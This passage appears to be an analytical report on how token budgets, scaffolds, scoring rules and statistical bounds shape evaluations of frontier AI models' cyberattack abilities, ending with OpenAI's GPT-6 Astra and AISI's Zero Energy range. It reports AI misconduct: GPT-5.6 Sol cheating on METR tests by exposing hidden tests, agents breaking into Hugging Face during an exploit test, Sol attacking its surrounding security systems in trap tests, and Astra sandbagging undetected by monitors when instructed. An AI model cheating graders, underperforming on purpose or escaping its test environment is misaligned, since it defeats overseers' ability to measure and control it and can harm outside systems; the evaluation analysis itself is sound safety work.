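Both budgets may also be too small to measure a 40-hour threshold. At 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work, a 40-hour task would take 60 million tokens, so a 50-million-token test would end before the model finished. Newer models may need fewer tokens. If they don't, the measured trend will flatten before it reaches 40 hours, and testers will need a larger budget to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

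### Why AISI kept the small budget

AISI kept the cap and a simple scaffold partly so that it could compare results over time, and partly because it needed models to fail some tasks. To find a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%, a tester needs tasks long enough for the model to fail at least a fifth of the time. AISI wrote in May that without the cap, success rates were so high that it couldn't calculate a horizon.

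The cap produces those failures, but it changes what the horizon measures. A model that uses fewer tokens than an earlier one can finish longer tasks before it reaches the cap, so the horizon rises even if both models would solve the same tasks without a cap.

By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 failed so few of the longest tasks, even under the cap, that AISI's upper error margins for both models were very wide. The collection had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which took 12 hours, and AISI had few human timings for them.

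This makes July's 14-hour figure less reliable than it looks. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate lies beyond any task that the models attempted. The fit probably gives a finite horizon only because it is penalised, and if so, a different penalty would give a different number. The 2-hour figure is also odd, because The Decoder lists GPT-5.5 among the models in the July analysis, and that model had solved nearly all the longest tasks within the small budget. Failures on shorter tasks probably lowered its curve. The direction of the budget effect is well supported, but the exact warning times above are not. By late November 2026, AISI had not published a newer analysis of cyber horizons.

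### Budgets meant to reach a plateau

METR tries to avoid the problem by giving models so many tokens that the choice of budget stops mattering. Its July note quotes Kwa, West and colleagues, who set token limits high enough for success rates to plateau. If success rates do plateau, a larger budget wouldn't change the resulting horizon.

But METR acknowledges that this measure isn't well defined when success never levels off. That is usually the case in AISI's capture-the-flag tests. McFadyen and colleagues add that a limit on turns or time can cause an apparent plateau, so a tester may think the model has stopped improving when the scaffold has ended the run.

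METR's note sets out several alternatives without recommending one. A single score at a reasonable budget is enough if success depends little on spending, but if success keeps rising with spending, the measure should include it. One such measure is the *expenditure horizon*, the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget. Suppose an agent beats a hired hacker when each has $500 to break into a test network, but loses when each has $5,000. The expenditure horizon is between those amounts.

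This would suit cyber thresholds quite well, because a criminal group chooses between paying people and paying for tokens. But testers would need results from human experts at several budgets, and these are expensive to collect. The measure also becomes unstable when the two success curves have similar slopes, and it has no finite value once agents do better than the experts at every budget.

### Scoring can matter as much as budget

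In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In some runs the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The 50% horizon depended on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
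|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest of the three values is at least 24 times the lowest, while the larger budget raised AISI's frontier horizon only sevenfold. A factor of 24 is 4.6 doublings, or about 19 months of progress at one doubling every 4.2 months. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement.

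Discarding the runs gives such a wide interval because it leaves METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have shown where the success rate drops. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

The standard rule makes sense for software engineering, where a model that steals the answer hasn't done the job, but it suits hacking tests less well. An agent that breaks into the grading system hasn't carried out the intended attack, yet it has shown some of the skill the test is meant to measure. Scoring the run as a failure could underestimate the danger, while scoring it as a success would credit the model with solving a task it avoided.

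METR has since added much longer tasks, an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. In most hacking tests, as in coding, a program can check the result. A real intrusion also involves judgement, for example about which systems are worth searching and what might alert the defenders.

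Horizons may also grow more slowly on real work than in tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI, and argues that the 80% horizon for this work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted. Naam suggests that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, while ordinary work is messier. The data come from research inside an AI company, so they are weak evidence about cyberattacks. But if attacks on real networks follow the same pattern, both warning times for the 40-hour threshold are too short.

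## How can a model's capability ceiling be estimated?

One objection to looking for a model's capability ceiling is that no ceiling exists if the budget is unlimited. An agent that could try forever would eventually guess the hidden string in a capture-the-flag task without showing any hacking skill. Even the straight line in AISI's illustration reaches 100% at about 400 billion tokens.

This is true of unlimited budgets, but no attacker has one. A ceiling becomes useful once the tester states whose ceiling it is, meaning how much the attacker can spend, what tools they have and how skilled they are. The attackers in this table are invented examples, with tokens again priced at 20 cents per million:

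| | Novice | Criminal group | State agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $100 | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Tokens this buys | 500 million | 250 billion | 25 trillion |
| Tools | Free hacking software | A custom scaffold, stolen passwords | Copies of the target's systems |
| Skill | Follows the agent's advice | Corrects the agent when it gets stuck | Retrains the model |

A 50-million-token run costs AISI about $10, so even this novice could afford ten of them. McFadyen and colleagues suggest using the high-budget end of the capability curve to learn about well-funded attackers, and the low-budget end to learn how accessible the capability is to people with little money.

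A ceiling stated in dollars also rises when tokens get cheaper, even if the model stays the same. In AISI's illustration, if the price halved, the same attacker could afford twice as many tokens, which would add about 5.4 percentage points.

Skill can determine whether a larger budget helps at all. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes an astronomy case study in which agents received different amounts of information about how to do the task. With no information, a larger budget lowered the average score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because the agents pursued a wrong approach further. With some information, it raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38. With the full procedure, every run already matched the reference score, so budget made no difference. This is a single task unrelated to hacking, but an attacker who can tell the agent how a target works may well make better use of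 each token.

### Raising the budget until the curve flattens

The most direct way to find a ceiling is to keep raising the budget until success stops rising. For example, the tester runs every task with a budget of 50 million tokens and calculates g_cap, the increase in success over the last doubling of the budget. If success is still rising, the tester raises the budget and repeats the test. AISI treats a score as a lower bound if success was still rising when the budget ran out.

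A curve can flatten for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, such as a limit on turns. At 64,000 tokens a turn, a run capped at 250 turns ends at about 16 million tokens, even if the tester nominally allows 100 million. The curve is flat from 16 million onward.

Time limits can be harder to notice. In McFadyen and colleagues' software and mathematics tests, the scaffold stopped any command that ran for more than three minutes and returned an error. Cracking a set of passwords can take much longer, so the same rule could make a solvable hacking task impossible. McFadyen and colleagues also limited each call to the model to 90 minutes and repeated every run that hit this limit.

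Poor memory handling is another cause. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that agents with more turns often got stuck repeating the same command. The context window also limited long runs, especially when the scaffold had no way to trim old text.

Sometimes a model fails because the task is broken. Wei and colleagues removed 10 of the 100 tasks in InterCode CTF, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, because they were unsolvable. With those tasks included, no model could have scored above 90%, and a tester might have mistaken that cap for a limit of the model.

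A curve can also be flat because the test stopped before the rise began. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who raised the budget from 1 million to 20 million would have seen a completion rate of zero throughout. Counting completed steps helps because models make partial progress at much smaller budgets.

Testers should look at how the failed runs ended to tell a real plateau from a false one. If most hit a limit on turns or time, the tester can lift the limit and try again. If the agents kept repeating themselves, a better scaffold might help. Running a known solution in the same environment shows whether the task is solvable. Readers of published results usually can't make these checks. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 47 gave no time limit and 34 didn't state the number of separate runs per task.

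In July 2026 AISI was developing *minimum informative budgets*, its term for the token budgets beyond which extra tokens no longer add to a model's reach (the share of tasks it solves in at least two runs). A failure above such a budget is better evidence that the model can't do the task, because a failure below it may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens.

Checking reach is sensible because newly solvable tasks are more likely to change a verdict about danger than a higher overall success rate, which can keep rising because the model solves the same tasks more often. But the rule of two successes misses tasks that the model solves only occasionally, so the budget could be too small. The budget would also need regular updating, since AISI reports that the latest models scored even higher with budgets of 100 million tokens or more.

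### Extrapolating from cheaper runs

AISI would like to forecast high-budget performance from cheaper runs, but lists this as an open question. The simplest method is to fit a straight line to the success rate against the logarithm of the budget. Suppose a model solves 5% of tasks with 1 million tokens, 10% with 3 million and 15% with 10 million. The best-fitting line is approximately:

success rate = 5% + 10 points × log10(tokens in millions)

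This predicts 20% at 30 million tokens and 25% at 100 million. Here are two models that would both produce those three measurements:

| Token budget | Straight-line forecast | Model that levels off | Model with late gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 million | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 million | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 30 million | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| 100 million | 25% | 15% | 45% |

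The model that levels off has already solved everything it can, because the remaining tasks need ideas it never generates. The model with late gains can also solve a group of long tasks, but each takes 40 million to 80 million tokens. If a developer's danger threshold were 40%, a straight-line forecast would put both models below it, which would be wrong for the model with late gains. No analysis of the success rates up to 10 million tokens could identify which model that was.

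Measurement error is a smaller problem in this example. If the measured success rate at 10 million tokens were two points too high or too low, the forecast for 100 million tokens would be off by about four points.

A tester could check a forecasting method on older models by fitting a line to the first 10 million tokens of each run and comparing the forecast with the result at 50 million. This would take little extra compute, because the long runs already exist. But newer models have had steeper curves on cyber tasks, so a method that worked for last year's models could still underestimate this year's.

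### Extrapolating to more attempts

Forecasts about repeated runs have the same weakness. A model that fails a task in all five runs might solve it within 50, or might never be able to solve it.

A tester can get some idea of which is more likely by looking at how many tasks had one success, two successes and so on. But *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proved that these counts generally can't settle the question. With n runs per task, the counts determine the share of tasks a model would solve within k runs only when k is no larger than n. More tasks with n runs each would make the counts more precise but wouldn't remove this limit.

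Let p be the success rate on a task. From n runs per task, we can estimate only the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ across tasks. The chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which depends on powers of p up to p^k. When k is larger than n, we lack some of the averages needed to estimate the average chance of k failures in a row.

Two small collections of tasks illustrate Singh and Singh's argument. In the first, success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. In the second, half the tasks have a success rate of about 21% and the other half about 79%. With three runs per task, both collections produce zero, one, two and three successes a quarter of the time each, so the data are identical. After 50 runs per task, about 2% of the tasks in the first collection would remain unsolved, compared with about one in 290,000 in the second.

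Singh and Singh also measured the practical effect, using public data with 10,000 attempts at each problem. They calculated the range of failure rates after 1,000 attempts that a tester with only 16 attempts per problem could not have ruled out. In four case studies from mathematics and programming, the highest rate in that range was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts per problem, the data almost exactly determined the failure rate in one of the four cases, where a single very hard problem accounted for nearly all the failures.

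A forecaster can get a single answer by assuming a shape for the distribution of success rates, as Feng and colleagues did with the beta distribution. Singh and Singh don't object to this, but they want forecasters to publish the full range of possibilities alongside the prediction. Other methods have clearer faults. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fitting a line on two logarithmic scales often predicted success rates above 100%. Another method consistently underestimated success after many attempts, which is the more dangerous error for someone trying to rule out that a model has reached a danger threshold.

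*EarlyEval* (2026) saves money differently, by training classifiers to predict from the early part of a run whether the agent will succeed, so that the tester can stop the run. On three agent benchmarks, this substantially reduced token use while preserving each agent's overall score. The method seems risky for finding a ceiling, though, because the classifiers learn from other agents' runs. If none of those agents recovered after 40 million tokens, the classifiers have no examples of such a recovery and could easily stop the run that would have revealed a new capability.

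### Improving the agent

An attacker can do more than pay for extra tokens. Wei and colleagues, a team led from Princeton University, studied five ways to improve a hacking agent without help from a human expert or a stronger model:

| Method | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Starts the task afresh several times |
| More rounds | Lets the agent take more turns in each run |
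| Prompt refinement | Has the model revise its instructions after each failure |
| Self-training | Trains the model on its own successful runs |
| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign how the agent plans and uses tools |

The study used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, with an existing hacking scaffold from which the option to give up had been removed. The main comparison used the 90 solvable tasks in InterCode CTF, which come from a competition for high school students. The study used 54 of these tasks to develop the agent and kept the other 36 for the final test.

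Computing was limited to eight hours on one H100 AI chip, at a total cost of less than $36. The agent initially solved 58% of the test tasks in a single run of up to 20 rounds. Within the computing limit, the best method raised this by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%. On 36 tasks, that means solving about 29 instead of 21.

Prompt refinement helped most, although it needs only one extra call to the model per attempt. Some of the gain came from retrying, because the 58% figure is based on one attempt per task, while the improved figure counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. But prompt refinement did better than plain retries, so reviewing its failures also helped the agent.

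Self-training on only 33 successful runs improved the model, and the improvement carried over to the test tasks. After ten passes through the data instead of five, the model did better on its first attempt at the development tasks, but its attempts became more alike and retrying helped less. Workflow refinement also produced better agents, though their scores varied a lot from one version to the next.

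How much of this an attacker can use depends on whether the target keeps a record of what has happened. Wei and colleagues call an environment *stateful* if the attacker can't reset it. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords. An attacker taking apart a program on their own computer can restart as often as they like, so that environment is *non-stateful*.

In a non-stateful environment, the attacker can retry and refine prompts on the target itself. In a stateful one, Wei and colleagues assume a single attempt, so the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand by gathering information about the target, building practice tasks that resemble it, and then retraining the model or redesigning the workflow. This preparation takes more compute, so a small budget is mainly dangerous in non-stateful environments. A tester should therefore estimate a separate ceiling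 for each type of environment.

Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes the capabilities within an attacker's reach as a bubble around the tested model. The bubble is larger if the company lets customers retrain the model or query it repeatedly, and larger still if the model is open-weight, since anyone can then retrain it. Wei also suggests the bubble could matter in American negligence law, which considers whether a risk was foreseeable.

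The exact gain of 40% probably won't apply to today's best models, because Wei and colleagues tested a fairly small model on school-level tasks, where a stronger one would have had less room to improve. They also tried only simple methods, so a determined attacker might have gained more. The study is good evidence that testing an agent once, as supplied, can miss a lot of improvement that takes little effort to achieve.

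More elaborate scaffolding doesn't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these specialised coding agents, from Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, with its default scaffolds, one of which simply has the agent act, read the result and act again. Neither coding agent seemed to give Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer time horizon than the default scaffolds did.

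A success, such as solving the Zero Energy range, proves that a model can do at least that much. But if ten improvements to the agent fail, an attacker may still find an eleventh that works. Improving the agent can therefore only raise the lower bound on the model's estimated capability. At a minimum, Wei and colleagues advise testers to increase the number of attempts and rounds until the success rate stops rising, and to publish evidence that it has.

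### Bounding the success rate with statistics

Statistics can limit how high the true success rate is likely to be, given a certain number of runs. If all n runs fail, the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the rate at which n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time.

| Runs, all failed | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
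| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Zero successes in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate of about 26%. An attacker with that rate would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in three independent tries.

When some runs succeed, the usual Clopper–Pearson method gives a range for the model's true success rate. For three successes in ten runs, the lower end, about 7%, is the rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end, about 65%, is the rate at which three or fewer would. A developer who reports "30%" from ten runs therefore hasn't shown whether the model is above or below a threshold of 20% or 50%.

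*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of odds. It defines an *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one test result within the test budget can shift the odds between acceptable and elevated risk. Suppose a dangerous model would succeed in 5% of runs and an acceptable one in 0.1%. A tester limited to ten runs can then get strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but only weak evidence that it is acceptable. One success in ten runs shifts the odds toward "dangerous" by a factor of 32, while ten failures shift them toward "acceptable" by a factor of only 1.7. Shifting the odds toward "acceptable" by a factor of 150 takes about 100 runs with no successes.

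These bounds account only for sampling error at the budget tested. A tight bound at a low budget can therefore be more misleading than a wide one at a high budget, because it looks like strong evidence of the model's ceiling when it only reflects what the model can do with that budget.

More runs reduce statistical uncertainty, while longer runs and better agents reduce uncertainty about what the model could do under better conditions. If a tester's first runs all fail, it makes sense to try longer runs before adding more short ones. Once the success rate seems to have stopped rising with longer runs, extra runs at the highest budget are more useful.

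### What a full evaluation costs

Tokens for a thorough test are fairly cheap by a frontier developer's standards. At AISI's average of about $10 per run, 59 runs on each of its 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $42,000. For The Last Ones, 59 runs would cost less than $5,000 even if each reached the $80 limit.

Outside testers may not have time for that many runs. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some get only days with a new model, when they used to get weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. At 1 million tokens a minute, 59 runs of 100 million tokens would take just over four days of continuous use.

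Harder tasks can also cost far more to build than to run. EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a version of a cyber benchmark in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. He said the Russian and North Korean governments also buy such flaws.

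*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) models what happens when a tester can't afford the full set of tasks. Using METR's data, Bova found that doubling the human time for a task roughly doubles the cost of running an AI on it. In Bova's model, a full evaluation covers every task length from those the AI solves 90% of the time to those it solves 10% of the time, and a tester short of money drops the hardest tasks first.

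Because a task's cost doubles when its length doubles, the longest tasks take most of the budget. Suppose that each doubling of length halves the model's odds of success, and that the full range of tasks spans a little over six doublings. With a quarter of the full budget, the tester loses almost two doublings from the top of the range, and the hardest tasks left are ones the model solves 30% of the time. With a tenth of the budget, the hardest tasks left are ones it solves half the time, and the tester has no data on anything harder.

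Bova simulated such tests every three months from 2025 to 2030, with a danger threshold at a 50% time horizon of about 291 hours. One simulated tester used a score that gave more weight to success on longer tasks. When money was short, the tester dropped the longest tasks, which lowered the highest score a model could reach. As a result, the tester detected late, or sometimes never, that models had crossed the threshold. Another tester fitted METR's logistic curve to the remaining tasks and had no such delay, even with large budget cuts.

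This is a useful argument for the logistic method, but the simulation is biased towards it because Bova generated the models' results from logistic curves. The curves also all had the same slope, although the slopes in the real data varied quite a lot. A real model might do better or worse on long tasks than its results on short ones suggest. When the longest tasks are missing, the fitted curve is an extrapolation, and it can be wrong in the same way as a straight line drawn through low-budget runs.

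Bova's model also assumes that the tester saves money by leaving tasks out. If the tester instead keeps every task and cuts all runs short, the long tasks look like failures and lower the fitted horizon. A tester who must save money should therefore run fewer tasks with an adequate budget, and report that the longest ones are missing.

### When the model underperforms or cheats

None of these methods would work on a model that deliberately underperformed. Its curve would flatten at a low level, any forecast from its low-budget runs would be too low, and a better scaffold might not help. Additional runs would make the tester more confident in the wrong success rate. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are increasingly learning when they're being evaluated, which would make deliberate underperformance easier.

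Cheating can make the estimate too high. A longer run gives an agent more time to find the intended attack, but also more time to find a flaw in the grader, so the success rate may keep rising because of cheating. Testers can check for this by reading the transcripts of the late successes, which are usually few. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, a rise from 15% to 17% would come from about seven of a model's 355 runs.

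## What happened when a model reached the highest cyber threshold?

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the higher of its two cyber thresholds. OpenAI hadn't measured the model's maximum capability, but it didn't need to, because a few successes against difficult targets showed that the model had reached the threshold. Three months later, a British government test gave the decision some independent support. It also showed how a limit of 50 million tokens could have hidden much of the model's ability.

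### From High to Critical in seven months

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes as a precaution. Because of the High rating, the model needed cyber safeguards before release. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers on what users send and receive, and searches past activity for abuse. It strengthened these safeguards with each later release, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also assessed as High and not Critical.

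In July, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it tightened isolation, network controls and monitoring. Astra was not involved in the break-in, and the pause was a response to the incident, not to a capability threshold.

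OpenAI first warned publicly about Astra's own abilities on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, after a few days of evaluations, the company had concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, which covered isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, and encryption to protect the model's weights from theft. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. The monitors read the model's reasoning and alert a security team to risky actions.

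OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter requirements for them, and restarted the large run it had paused on 28 August. It declared Astra Critical four days later. On 3 September it released the model and described the safeguards in its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI imposed most of the restrictions on development before it was sure that Astra was Critical. By the time it reached that conclusion, the stricter controls were in place and the large run had resumed. If the company had waited for a firm finding, Astra would have spent more than three weeks in development with weaker protection.

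The September declaration mainly affected the release. OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra, and against Astra attacking something without being asked. To prevent criminal use, OpenAI limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. It also trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran a test in which attackers can retry. The model passes that test at a budget of n attempts only if all n attacks fail.

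To deal with unauthorised actions by the model, OpenAI added monitors that can stop a running task. It also set traps based on the Hugging Face incident, giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and watching whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

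### A perfect score on ExploitBench

OpenAI had previously used its own capture-the-flag tasks and a benchmark called CVE-Bench to judge whether a model's cyber capability was High. It retired both before assessing Astra because models had become too good at them. Astra's most striking result on the replacement tests was 100% on ExploitBench.

ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, all already public and fixed. The agent must turn each flaw into an exploit, given the vulnerable source code, a short description, the fix, and copies of the program from before and after the fix. The grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The agent makes five attempts at each flaw and gets full credit if any attempt reaches the last stage.

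This scoring method is useful for assessing danger because an attacker needs only one working exploit. But a score of 100% doesn't mean the model succeeds every time. A model that wrote a working exploit in 56% of its runs on each flaw would have an even chance of a perfect score. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so ExploitBench also can't measure how much Astra's ability depends on budget.

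Some of the score may come from memory. In one task, Astra received the description and fix for a flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to take control of the program. This still takes skill, but it is weak evidence that Astra could exploit a current browser, whose makers have already fixed both flaws.

OpenAI therefore built a newer set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra achieved full control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer output tokens. It also found and used two zero-days during the test. The zero-days are better evidence than the perfect score because the model can't have memorised a published account of them.

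noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, gives Astra's score on the newer set as 39.0% and treats the gap between 39% and 100% as a sign that the old benchmark is exhausted. The text of OpenAI's system card doesn't confirm the figure. If it's right, part of the gap may come from the scoring. Since 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8 flaws, the figure is probably an average over repeated runs, whereas ExploitBench counts the best of five. If every flaw had a 39% chance of yielding to a single run, 92% of them would yield within five. If Astra always exploits about eight of the flaws and never the others, five runs are no better than one.

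OpenAI plotted a capability curve for ExploitGym, showing the share of 869 challenges solved against output tokens. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol overall and needed fewer tokens, especially for shorter solutions. noze gives Astra's final score as 42.4%, which would leave more than half of the challenges unsolved at the token cap.

Two further tests used private programs or mostly unknown flaws, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results. SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering. Astra fully solved 99.2% of its challenges within four tries, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens. In Sandbox Bench, models attack 22 pieces of software similar to those OpenAI uses internally. Astra broke into ten and GPT-5.6 Sol into one.

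### The browser and the operating system

None of these benchmarks matches the wording of the Critical threshold, which is about unknown flaws in hardened systems that people depend on. OpenAI ran a closer test in a laboratory, where it had Astra attack widely used software, including a browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI hasn't named the products because some copies may still be vulnerable.

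Astra received a goal, the source code, working builds and a few standard research tools. It also had web access, OpenAI's highest reasoning setting and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of the problem in parallel. OpenAI's experts supervised the tests and checked the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the released version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. The finished attack ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. Astra also found several unknown flaws in the operating system and built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, all in less than 12 hours.

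The request to adapt the browser attack was a small amount of human help. This help doesn't weaken the result much, because an attacker could easily have noticed the same problem by trying the exploit on the official version.

The budget is harder to judge. If all 64 subagents had worked on the browser for the full 41 hours, that would be more than 2,600 agent-hours. OpenAI gives no token count, cost or number of attempts, so nobody outside the company can work out what such an exploit would cost an attacker. OpenAI could apply the Critical threshold without this information because the threshold's wording doesn't include a budget, but readers would need it to judge whether a small criminal gang could do the same.

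### Does Irregular's assessment contradict OpenAI's?

Irregular tested Astra before release, in cooperation with OpenAI. Its main test, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
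| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Below the top level, the labels were a poor guide to difficulty, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The Elite challenges do seem harder. Astra failed all seven, which would happen only about 3% of the time if it could solve them at the same rate as the Hard ones. But seven failures are also compatible with a true solve rate as high as 35%.

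Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This appears to contradict OpenAI's Critical finding, which was based on successful attacks against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

Astra's failures in Irregular's tests probably don't contradict its successes in OpenAI's, because the set-ups were so different. For its browser test, Irregular switched off the content sandbox, a barrier that confines a malicious page. Astra ran its own code inside the browser, but Irregular notes that a complete attack would also require escaping the sandbox. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra did escape. Web access and dozens of subagents may have helped OpenAI's agents, while Irregular ran its tests without public internet access. Irregular doesn't say how many tokens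 it allowed. "Fully hardened" may also be a stricter standard than "hardened".

Irregular's results do bear on how many hardened systems Astra can break into. The threshold requires exploits in "many" of them, though OpenAI's announcement describes this more loosely as the ability to exploit flaws across many "well-protected" systems. OpenAI has described two successes in its own tests, and Irregular recorded none against its fully hardened targets. This evidence shows that Astra can break into some hardened systems, and "many" is an extrapolation. That extrapolation is fair because browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully defended software, but Irregular's evidence alone wouldn't have justified it.

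Irregular also tested longer attacks and narrower skills. On ten multi-stage attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it solved nine of the ten at least once. On tasks that test evasion, or avoiding detection, the two models were almost equal, at 52% and 51%. OpenAI reports that Irregular estimated the cost of each Astra success at roughly a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

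OpenAI's system card reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform on evaluations, could do so without the monitors detecting it. This is another reason for caution about Astra's failures, although nobody has reported that it underperformed deliberately in Irregular's tests. Its successes would be valid even if it had.

### Zero Energy

The strongest outside evidence came on 1 December, when AISI published its results on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence authority, helped review the security design.

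Help Net Security describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own account system. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and the machines ran endpoint protection, software that detects and blocks malicious activity. The agent started on a machine with standard hacking tools and network access, but no login details. It had to obtain the research administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can often use in its place.

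AISI had planted weaknesses for the agent to find in its earlier ranges, but it planted no route to the goal in Zero Energy. The NCSC's review didn't find a complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

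Two models solved it in every run they completed:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |
| Median tokens | 73.1 million | Not reported | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs is a small sample, but success in all twelve makes a true success rate below about 74% unlikely.

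AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and the internal workings of operating systems. It hadn't seen this on its earlier ranges, where models could succeed by finding the planted weaknesses one after another, but Zero Energy required something closer to original research.

CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* links this behaviour to OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models are Critical. The link is a good one because Zero Energy tests a whole attack on a network, apart from the initial break-in, and so bears on the threshold's attack condition. OpenAI's detailed evidence in September was mostly about writing exploits for single programs, which is relevant to the exploit condition.

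### What a 50-million-token limit would have hidden

Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs used at least 73.1 million tokens. The model never failed when it had enough tokens, but if AISI had stopped every run at 50 million, as it did in its capture-the-flag tests, it would have measured a success rate of 50% or less.

A smaller limit might have hidden the ability completely. The median cost and the median token count together imply a price of about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, the $50 run used about 22 million tokens. It was the fastest run and probably one of the cheapest, so a tester with a limit of 20 million tokens might well have recorded no successes at all. (This assumes that the model would have worked in the same way up to the limit.)

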